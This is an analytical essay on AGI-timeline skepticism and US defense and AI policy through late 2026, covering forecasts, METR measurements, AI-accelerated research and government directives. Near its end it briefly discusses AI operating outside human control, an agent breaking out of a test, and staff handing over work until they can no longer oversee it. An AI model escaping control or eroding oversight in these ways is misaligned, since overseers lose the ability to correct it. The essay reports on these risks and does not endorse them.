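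Farrell's evidence was Schmidt and Xu's essay, a WIRED article by Graham Webster about the officials behind Biden's chip controls, and an essay he had written with Abraham Newman. None of it depended on GPT-5, and much of it wasn't about AI. China had shown it could cut off supplies of rare earths, metals that American industry needs. This would have weakened the consensus even if GPT-5 had been a success. Farrell was also already a skeptic, which may have made him quick to conclude that the consensus had collapsed.

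GPT-5 mostly gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. Transformer reasonably warned that GPT-5 would give people like Sacks "a false sense of security", but the Action Plan shows that the White House had dropped AGI from its public strategy two weeks before the release.

### The bubble argument

The disappointment also encouraged people who thought investors were paying too much for AI companies. Altman partly agreed. At a dinner with reporters in August, he said that investors as a whole were "overexcited about AI", but also that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

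The bubble argument is mainly about data centers. Lindsay cites a McKinsey estimate that they will cost more than $5 trillion by 2030, and mentions their "exorbitant replacement costs". AI chips become outdated much faster than railways or power stations. If chips made up half of a $3 trillion investment and lasted five years, replacing them would cost $300 billion a year, before paying for electricity or staff. AI companies would need enormous sales just to maintain the data centers they had already built.

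Circular financing makes demand harder to judge. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and the AI company reports $10 billion in new funding, although no outside customer has paid for anything. This can be sensible if customers turn up later, but if they don't, the chip maker loses both its investment and its best buyer. Many commentators raised this concern after Nvidia announced plans in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips.

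Lindsay, who fears a financial crisis more than superintelligence, notes that a crash could coincide with a bitter American election season and with China completing its military preparations for Taiwan. He doesn't explain how a crash would weaken a country's defenses, but the financial crisis of 2008 is a precedent. It greatly increased the federal deficit, and Congress's efforts to reduce the deficit led to automatic cuts in defense spending in 2013.

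Lindsay's comparison depends heavily on his view that the chance of AGI is approximately zero. Suppose the chance of a crash is 30 percent and an intelligence explosion would do a hundred times as much damage. The explosion is then the greater danger if its chance is above 0.3 percent. Someone who puts the chance of AGI at 5 percent could agree with everything Lindsay says about the bubble and still worry more about AGI.

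### Overvalued or stalled?

AI can keep improving during a bubble, though people often treated a bubble as proof that it had stopped. If five companies sell similar models, competition may push prices so low that customers get most of the benefit and investors lose money, however good the models become. The clustering that Sacks welcomed is therefore bad news for anyone who paid a high price for shares in one of the five. So are the open-source models, which he observed offer most of the capability at a fraction of the cost.

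AI stocks can fall because AI has advanced. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that seemed cheap to train. Companies could also make good profits for years by selling today's models, even if nobody built a better one.

A market crash and a slowdown in AI progress could still cause each other. Investors who bought shares expecting superintelligence would presumably sell if progress stopped, and companies that ran out of money would have to train smaller models. A fall in share prices alone therefore doesn't show which came first.

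### Why one launch proved little

GPT-5 was one company's product, designed for a service with 700 million weekly users. OpenAI had good reason to make it cheap to run, which could mean making it less capable than it might have been. Altman claimed that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, but it illustrates why a mass-market product is a poor measure of what a laboratory can do.

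Many of the complaints were also about matters such as the loss of a chatbot's friendly tone, which has no bearing on whether it can plan a cyberattack. According to Transformer, GPT-5 was in line with earlier progress on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, although METR had warned that such scores may overstate how useful AI is in real work.

Given what Altman had promised, GPT-5 was fairly likely to disappoint whether or not progress had stalled. Suppose an official thought there was a 30 percent chance of a stall, and that a poor reception was 80 percent likely in a stall and 60 percent likely otherwise. The reception should have raised the official's estimate of a stall to about 36 percent. That increase is a reason to look at other evidence, but it is far too small to justify the phrase "effectively proven wrong".

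The episode was stronger evidence against Altman's reliability as a forecaster. He had encouraged people to expect something close to AGI, then delivered a moderate upgrade. Officials had reason to trust his next forecast less, as the skeptics had advised.

### What happened to the bubble?

Revenue grew much faster than the bubble argument implied. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, reached $65 billion by August 2026. That was more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that leaves out some costs, was also reportedly positive in its latest quarter. These figures come from a Bloomberg report that cited unnamed sources.

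In May, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its run rate of $47 billion. By August its run rate was $65 billion, so the same valuation was about 15 times revenue, which was easier to justify but still very high. That $65 billion would cover only about a fifth of the yearly replacement bill in the example above. Other companies' sales would help to pay the bill, but Anthropic's growth doesn't show that the industry will earn back what it is spending.

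Some AI shares fell after GPT-5's release. Transformer reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, dropped 9 percent in the following week even though the company beat revenue expectations. Technology shares fell again that November, partly because investors were worried about the cost of data centers. In early 2026, software companies' shares fell because investors feared that AI would replace their products, which they would have had no reason to fear if they thought AI had stalled.

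By August 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, none of these falls had become the financial crisis Lindsay feared. This doesn't prove him wrong, because prices usually keep rising until a bubble bursts. Doubts about circular financing also continued. That month, *Fortune* reported that a data center deal between OpenAI and Nvidia was $145 billion smaller than earlier reports had suggested, and linked this to concerns about artificial demand for chips.

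### Did anyone take it back?

Neither Sacks nor Krishnan appears to have retracted what he wrote in 2025. Sacks was still criticizing the "doomer" mindset in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By August he had left his White House post and was attacking Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. His emphasis had changed, however. In 2025 he had called AGI overhyped, and now he wrote that frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize". That claim fits his older fear of a monopoly, but it is odd given his view that people exaggerate AI's dangers.

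Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026. Four weeks later, the host of the podcast *Law, disrupted* asked him whether the administration had flip-flopped by promising light regulation and then holding back powerful models. Krishnan disputed this, saying the government could oppose a large AI bureaucracy and still want time to protect power plants and water systems before hackers got access to a model like Anthropic's Mythos.

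He also said that the government had felt "caught by surprise" by Anthropic's models. This suggests that dismissing AGI hadn't helped the White House prepare for the narrower capabilities that arrived within a year. It doesn't refute his claim that the idea of imminent AGI had been proven wrong, since a model can be good at hacking without being AGI.

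## How have the skeptics' predictions fared?

Sriram Krishnan declared forecasts of imminent AGI wrong before most of their dates had passed. A prediction can be graded fairly only if its date has arrived or if it names a fault that people can look for in today's models. A forecast whose date is still ahead remains open, however unlikely it seems, and the same rule has to apply to forecasts that AGI will arrive soon.

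Some of the best-known claims are too vague to check. Alexandr Wang, for instance, gave no date when he testified to the House in July 2023. No test could show whether a model has the "genuine metacognition", or awareness of its own thinking, that Horowitz and Kahn found missing in 2025. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) relies on the survey in which 76 percent of AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Although the paper's title is about timing, the survey question was about a method. Developers have since changed their methods, so those researchers could be right even if AGI arrives next year.

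The claims that are specific enough stood like this in early December 2026:

| Claim | Who and when | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI won't arrive within five years | Mahmoudian and Kitchen, July 2023 | No AGI so far | Open until July 2028 |
| "AGI by 2027" is too bullish | Kannegieter, August 2024 | No AGI so far | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Models can't reason about unfamiliar problems, and fixing this will take new tools and more time | Kannegieter | New training methods greatly improved reasoning within two years | Partly held |
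| Good public training data could run out around 2028 | Kannegieter | Models have kept improving | Open until 2028 |
| AI that sometimes invents facts will be useless for AI research | Kannegieter | AI appears to have sped up research at Anthropic | Failed |
| Models invent facts | Kannegieter; Horowitz and Kahn, September 2025 | They still do | Held |
| Models reason shallowly | Horowitz and Kahn | The best models solve research-level mathematics | Failed |
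| Models cope badly with new situations | Horowitz and Kahn | They solve unfamiliar games but often fail at real work | Partly held |
| Models lack long-term memory | Horowitz and Kahn | Added software supplies some | Partly held |
| Models don't keep learning once in use | Horowitz and Kahn | No leading model is known to do this | Held |
| Companies will scrap 40 percent of AI agent deployments by 2027 | The research firm Gartner, cited by Horowitz and Kahn | Too early to count | Open |
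| Superintelligence is unlikely in 2026 | Horowitz, early 2026 | None has appeared | Held |
| The chance of AGI in 2027, 2030 or 2041 is approximately zero | Lindsay, November 2025 | None of these years has come | Open |

Some of the reasons the skeptics gave have proved wrong. None of their long-range forecasts about AGI has failed, but none could have by now unless AGI had arrived early.

Kannegieter's main evidence about reasoning was how models performed on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. In July 2024 the best model solved 43 percent of them, while people averaged 84 percent. He argued that prompting a model to work step by step wouldn't help much, because the model would still have to choose the right steps. He was right that bigger models alone would not be enough, but within weeks, in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason in steps before answering. By July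 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the original ARC test, according to ARC Prize.

He also wrote that an AI researcher that built on its own fabrications would soon be useless. But a company can run a model's code and throw away what fails, so a model that still fabricates can do useful AI research.

The evidence on memory is similarly mixed. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 without OpenAI's memory software, so some of its memory comes from the software around the model. That may not matter to a user, but it matters more for learning, because a model can use notes to recall what it did without getting any better at the task.

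Lindsay's odds must be judged differently, because a single outcome rarely proves a probability wrong. Suppose "approximately zero" means one in a thousand for 2027, and another forecaster says one in two. If the year passes without AGI, that favors Lindsay by only about two to one, since the other forecaster also gave that outcome a one-in-two chance. If AGI arrives, that favors the other forecaster by 500 to one. Lindsay could also be right by his own definition even if others say AGI has arrived, because he requires one system to exceed people in *all* cognitive areas.

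### How quickly did AI improve?

METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown enormously since GPT-4:

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
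| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's "Time Horizon 1.1", published in January 2026. In March METR corrected its analysis, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. Even with the full 20 percent reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be almost 50 times GPT-4's. The uncorrected figures imply that the horizon doubled about every five months between those two models. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days in the January table and about four months in later estimates.

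METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, so its current tasks can't show whether the trend has continued since Mythos Preview.

AI improved even faster at mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the comparison isn't exact, but the corrections can't explain most of the gain. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's argument that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, which is hard to measure. Zvi says in his weekly newsletter,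 *AI #196*, that Claude and a human collaborator have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That claim is too recent to use in judging anyone's forecast.

Companies have also released several models since October. In *AI #195*, Zvi lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Hydrogen and Neon. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Random Archivist writes in *2027*, a personal blog post, that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to help improve AI.

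### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important new evidence is about AI research itself, because the imminence view depends on AI building better AI. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. The Indian Express gives the main results in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

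This is strong evidence against the view that progress stalled in 2025, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

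METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that the best evidence for the imminence view comes from a company with a stake in it and a handful of outsiders who saw its data.

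METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. At 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80 percent of that is about 0.7. AI alone would therefore have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure for the AI Futures Project. If progress were really only 1.4 times as fast, the same calculation would give about 1.3.

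Anthropic's employees think AI has a much larger effect on their own work. The Indian Express reports that those using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These are guesses from informal polls and interviews. They could be roughly right even if research overall speeds up by less, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

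AI can speed up research without setting off runaway progress. Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes twice as much research as the last, and each doubling also makes research 1.5 times faster. Each doubling then takes a third longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If each doubling made research 2.5 times faster instead, the next would take 20 percent less time, and progress would keep accelerating until something else ran short. A 1.7-fold speedup at one moment is compatible with either case.

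In "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement", Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that AI research did not yet sustain its own acceleration. METR's assessment two months later doesn't refute this, because it mostly measures how fast Anthropic is progressing rather than whether each gain will be enough to produce the next. McCandlish, who agrees with much of the assessment, said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

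Naam makes the best current case for doubt in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmarks with AI companies' records of real work. At an 80 percent success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

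Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could reduce OpenAI's 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers may also give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate. Even so, Naam's figures seriously undermine the claim that a 16-hour benchmark horizon proves AI can do two days of an employee's work unsupervised.

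Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This appears to conflict with METR's finding about training compute, but both could be true if the extra money went to staff, data and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, some of the acceleration would end when spending growth slowed.

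### How has the imminence side done?

The people who expected AGI soon have a similar record, with few clear failures because most of their dates are still ahead:

| Claim | Who and when | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in five to six years | Musk, July 2023 | No AGI so far | Open until July 2029 |
| AGI by about 2027 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | No AGI so far | Open until the end of 2027 |
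| AGI in one to three years | A prediction Senator Blumenthal cited, September 2024 | The first two years passed without it | Open until September 2027 |
| AGI within Trump's term | Altman, January 2025 | No AGI so far | Open until January 2029 |
| AGI in three to five years | Schmidt, April 2025 | No AGI so far | Open until April 2030 |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research by late 2026 | "AI 2027", April 2025 | METR's estimate is ahead of the scenario | Held, if METR is right |
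| AI completes software tasks that take people months by late 2026 | "AI 2027" | No published measurement comes close | Failed |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027 | "AI 2027" | The year hasn't begun | Open |
| AI carries out projects that take people a week in 2026 | McGuire, early 2026 | Possible in some fields, but not reliable in general | Partly held |
| The debate over AI hype ends in 2026 | McGuire | It continues | Failed |

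Altman's earlier remark that AGI might arrive in 2025 is left out because "might" is too weak to grade. Had he said AGI would arrive that year, it would be his side's clearest failed prediction.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and Horowitz both published forecasts for 2026 in the collection by McGuire and colleagues. McGuire's forecast about week-long projects is hard to judge. The length of task that models can complete would have to double about 1.3 times to go from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week, so at one doubling every four months, models would have reached it in about August. METR's tests can't confirm that they did, and Naam's data suggest that such a model would still fail at many short jobs.

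"AI 2027" describes faster progress than its authors expected, though many readers took it as a prediction. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of those authors, explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion. His median was already 2028, and others on the team had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning that things would probably go more slowly. Slower progress would therefore not have proved the authors wrong.

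The scenario's grades have also changed quickly. In an exchange in the newsletter Second Thoughts, a critic cites the authors' own earlier scoring, which put overall progress at 65 percent of what they had predicted but AI's boost to real work at only 17 percent. The critic argues that the overall figure depended too much on benchmarks and data center construction. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought METR's estimate put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's usefulness to researchers jumped within months, or the measurements are poor, or probably both.

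### Who changed their minds?

On 19 November, Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article on the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. By then, several AI forecasters had revised their predicted dates because of an assessment METR had published two weeks earlier.

The AI Futures Project made the largest documented change in forecast. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this it means a system that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts Eli Lifland's earlier median for the superhuman researcher at about 2030.

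Less than a year before, the same group had moved in the opposite direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo said then that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April 2026 he moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only a slight change in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

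These authors' dates have changed too much for a government to build a program around any one of them, though they are right to revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, and they publish enough for others to catch their mistakes. Their model was also too cautious. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November.

Others also expected less. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Zvi also notes that the acceleration shows clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. In 2024, Kannegieter had relied on a statement by OpenAI's technology chief that the company's internal models were not far ahead of its public ones. Skeptics who judge progress from released products can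 no longer assume that this gap is small.

Zvi thinks some of the new forecasts are overreactions. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below half, and says that people who found METR's report shocking should have listened earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves. The skeptics had good reasons to discount the companies' claims, but this time an outside check mostly supported those claims.

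In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. If no such system exists by the end of November 2027, he won't have been wrong, since he thought that outcome more likely. His forecast will get more attention in Washington than most, because he headed AI safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself.

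### Why do many experts still say 2050?

A much larger group of experts remains closer to the skeptics. In a survey from April and May 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predicting events) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel thought that was about 80 percent likely, which implies roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

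Under the survey's definition, AGI would have to outperform 90 percent of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher well before it had a system that was also a better diplomat, therapist and trial lawyer, so the definition explains some of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo would reply that the AI researcher would soon build systems that could do the other jobs. The experts who say 2050 presumably doubt this or expect the AI researcher itself much later.

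The experts also answered before METR's assessment and before GPT-6 Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute has itself said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The 2050 forecast is therefore weaker support for the skeptics than it looks, though Naam says benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work. A planner who gave the surveyed experts and the AI Futures Project equal weight would still have to treat AGI in the next few years as a serious possibility.

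## How much influence did the skeptics keep after 2023?

Officials can ignore an accurate forecast or act on a bad one, so the skeptics' record as forecasters doesn't show how much they influenced policy. Several kinds of evidence bear on that, and all of them can mislead:

- Skeptics who hold office can draft orders and block others. But people in office don't always hold the views they publish later.
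- Official documents show what leaders want their staff to do. A missing word proves less, because drafters may leave out "AGI" to avoid having to define it.
- Budgets cost more than words. The Pentagon has asked for far more money for drones than for anything resembling AGI, but it would have little reason to pay for AGI even if it expected it soon, since private companies already do.
- Congress's choice of witnesses shows whom lawmakers want to hear. In July 2023, none of the three House witnesses endorsed Elon Musk's timeline. In March 2025, senators heard Jim Mitre ask them to prepare for AGI. But two hearings are a small sample.
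- Surveys of practitioners show what the people who carry out policy believe, or at least those who agree to answer.

A policy can also match the skeptics' advice for other reasons. Michael Horowitz wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, but so do companies that sell AI. There would be better evidence of influence if a skeptic had drafted the policy, or if an official had cited a skeptic's argument as the reason for a decision.

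### Before 2025

Under President Biden, Colin Kahl, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn all worked on policy at the Pentagon. Their influence on official texts is clearest in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Horowitz's office led its revision in January 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them, which is useful whether or not AGI arrives.

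People who worried about AGI had more influence over policy toward China. Transformer traces the chip controls of October 2022 to several officials and advisers whose careers had overlapped at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became technology advisers at the White House. The controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and concern about AGI spread through the administration afterward. That concern therefore better explains why officials kept tightening the controls than why they introduced them.

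Kahl, Horowitz and Kahn published their best-known criticisms of the AGI race after leaving government. Their jobs there show that people with a practical view of military AI had power before 2025, but not that anyone used it to argue against AGI.

### Adoption without AGI in 2025

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 avoided the term AGI and stressed adoption, as the skeptics wanted, but it also described the race for dominance that Kahl later criticized. Horowitz and Kahn's essay appeared two months later, so it can't have shaped the plan.

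Doubt about AGI mattered inside the White House, where Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks both expressed it, because it weakened the case for cutting off China's chip supply. This is good evidence that skepticism affected policy, but weaker evidence that the defense skeptics influenced it, because Krishnan and Sacks came from technology investing and chip makers had already been asking for looser export rules.

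In December, by contrast, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee, whose job includes planning for AGI. Even this order is open to interpretation, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list the committee among measures that put adoption ahead of new restrictions.

### What the documents of 2025 and 2026 adopt

| Document | Closer to the skeptics | Closer to the imminence view |
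|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Stresses adoption and leaves out AGI | Describes a race for dominance |
| Defense authorization act, December 2025 | Contains many measures to speed up adoption | Orders planning for AGI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Treats adoption rates as decisive | Demands the newest models within 30 days |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Concerns cybersecurity, not AGI | Seeks access to advanced models before release |
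| National security memorandum, 5 June 2026 | Requires testing, training and several suppliers | Seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Creates no AGI program | Treats frontier AI as needing outside auditors |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Uses the term for ordinary AI too | Puts "super intelligence" in its name |

Parts of the Pentagon's January strategy could have come from Horowitz's theory that organizational change is the hardest part of adopting a technology. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that becoming "AI-first" would mean redesigning the way the military works, rather than adding AI to existing routines. He gave each service chief and combatant commander 30 days to name someone to lead this work. Any office that denied a data request from the Pentagon's AI office would have to justify the denial within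 seven days. A board that met monthly could waive rules that Congress had not written into law.

Hegseth rejected other advice from the skeptics. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter had asked for more evaluators and a gradual introduction of new systems. The Department of War strategy instead lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It also says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that the Pentagon should accept some systems that don't reliably do what their users intend.

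The demand for new models within 30 days of their public release also fits poorly with the skeptics' views. Horowitz and Kahn think a country can do well with ordinary models if it uses them effectively. Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", which makes most sense if he expected AI to keep improving very quickly. He seems to have agreed with the imminence side about the pace of AI without mentioning AGI.

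### The reaction to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organizations, because it was so good at finding security holes. The model put pressure on an administration that had promised light regulation. Krishnan later defended holding back such models.

President Trump postponed an executive order on AI in May and signed it on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. The timing and Krishnan's remarks suggest that Mythos was a major reason for the order, though officials were also thinking about other models.

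Neither side can claim much credit for the order. It responds to a specific capability, which is consistent with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's criticism of AGI. But officials were reacting to the most advanced model available, and many skeptics had been telling them to pay less attention to such models.

### The June memorandum

Three days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that replaced Biden's. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It defines eleven terms, including "reliability" and "robustness". Its definition of robustness includes performing well outside the conditions a system was designed for, which is roughly the opposite of the brittleness that skeptics worry about.

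Many of the memorandum's orders could have come from the skeptics. Within 120 days, agencies had to submit standard methods for testing AI and develop a curriculum covering its limitations as well as its capabilities. They also had to change their buying procedures to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the emphasis on testing as a departure from earlier guidance. The memorandum is certainly more cautious than Hegseth's January strategy, but the government audit that October showed that staffing the tests is harder than ordering them.

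Other parts of the memorandum treat frontier AI as worth guarding. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes orders to protect frontier models, and the data centers that run them, from foreign adversaries. The memorandum also makes foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. Its goal of a "decisive and enduring" advantage resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's language, but the White House doesn't define the phrase. It could mean permanent dominance through superintelligence, or just better military software than China's.

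The White House had other reasons for the memorandum. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), cites "surging demand" for AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist for operations at the National Security Agency, says he thinks the memorandum is meant to manage the government's dependence on a technology it didn't design and can't replicate. That explanation fits particularly well with the clause telling agencies to make sure no company can disable or secretly change a system that troops rely on. After the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, officials had reason to include that clause without any prompting from skeptics.

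The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year, because AI is changing so quickly. The directive is the best evidence of the skeptics' influence, but other people now decide what it says. An update could keep the 2023 safeguards or weaken them.

A classified annex was also due within 90 days. It could contain plans for AGI, so their absence from the public text doesn't show that the government has none.

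### "Super intelligence" for everything

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", Associated Press, September 2026). The accord deals more with the companies' safety practices than with the AI adoption skeptics want or the race believers fear losing.

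On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head his new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported that month in "Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar". The name doesn't show that the skeptics had lost influence, because the administration was already using "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI. The term now reveals very little about what officials expect, a problem concept skeptics had long complained about.

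### A survey of practitioners

The best evidence of opinion among practitioners comes from a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, published in September 2026. IST offered $150 for completing the survey, and 111 of the 350 people it invited did so between 30 April and 15 July. Eighty-seven percent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

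The survey's respondents don't represent the whole national security community. IST recruited them through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It acknowledges that this probably attracted people who already thought AI was important, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's campaign group, supported the survey and partnered with IST on it. IST says supporters don't determine its conclusions, but they can still affect which questions it asks.

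| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | Median 2032; 63 percent said by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035 |
| When will AGI lead to superintelligence? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| Will there be reliable warning signs before AGI? | 39 percent confident, 39 percent skeptical |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
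| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1 percent |

These answers suggest that timing skeptics had limited influence on the respondents. IST also set a high bar for AGI, describing it as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in *all* domains.

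Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the survey's timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI. They don't compare them with the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the survey's four authors work. That same spring, the panel gave a median of 2050, 18 years later than the survey's. Both surveys used demanding definitions of AGI, so the gap probably has more to do with who answered than with how AGI was defined.

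The question about loss of control is harder to interpret. An AI "outside human control" could be an agent that breaks out of a test for a weekend or one that nobody can ever shut down. In their written answers, several respondents worried about a slower process in which staff hand over more and more work to AI until they can no longer oversee it. If many respondents were thinking of milder cases, that would explain why they considered loss of control fairly likely but extinction very unlikely. They also answered before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July.

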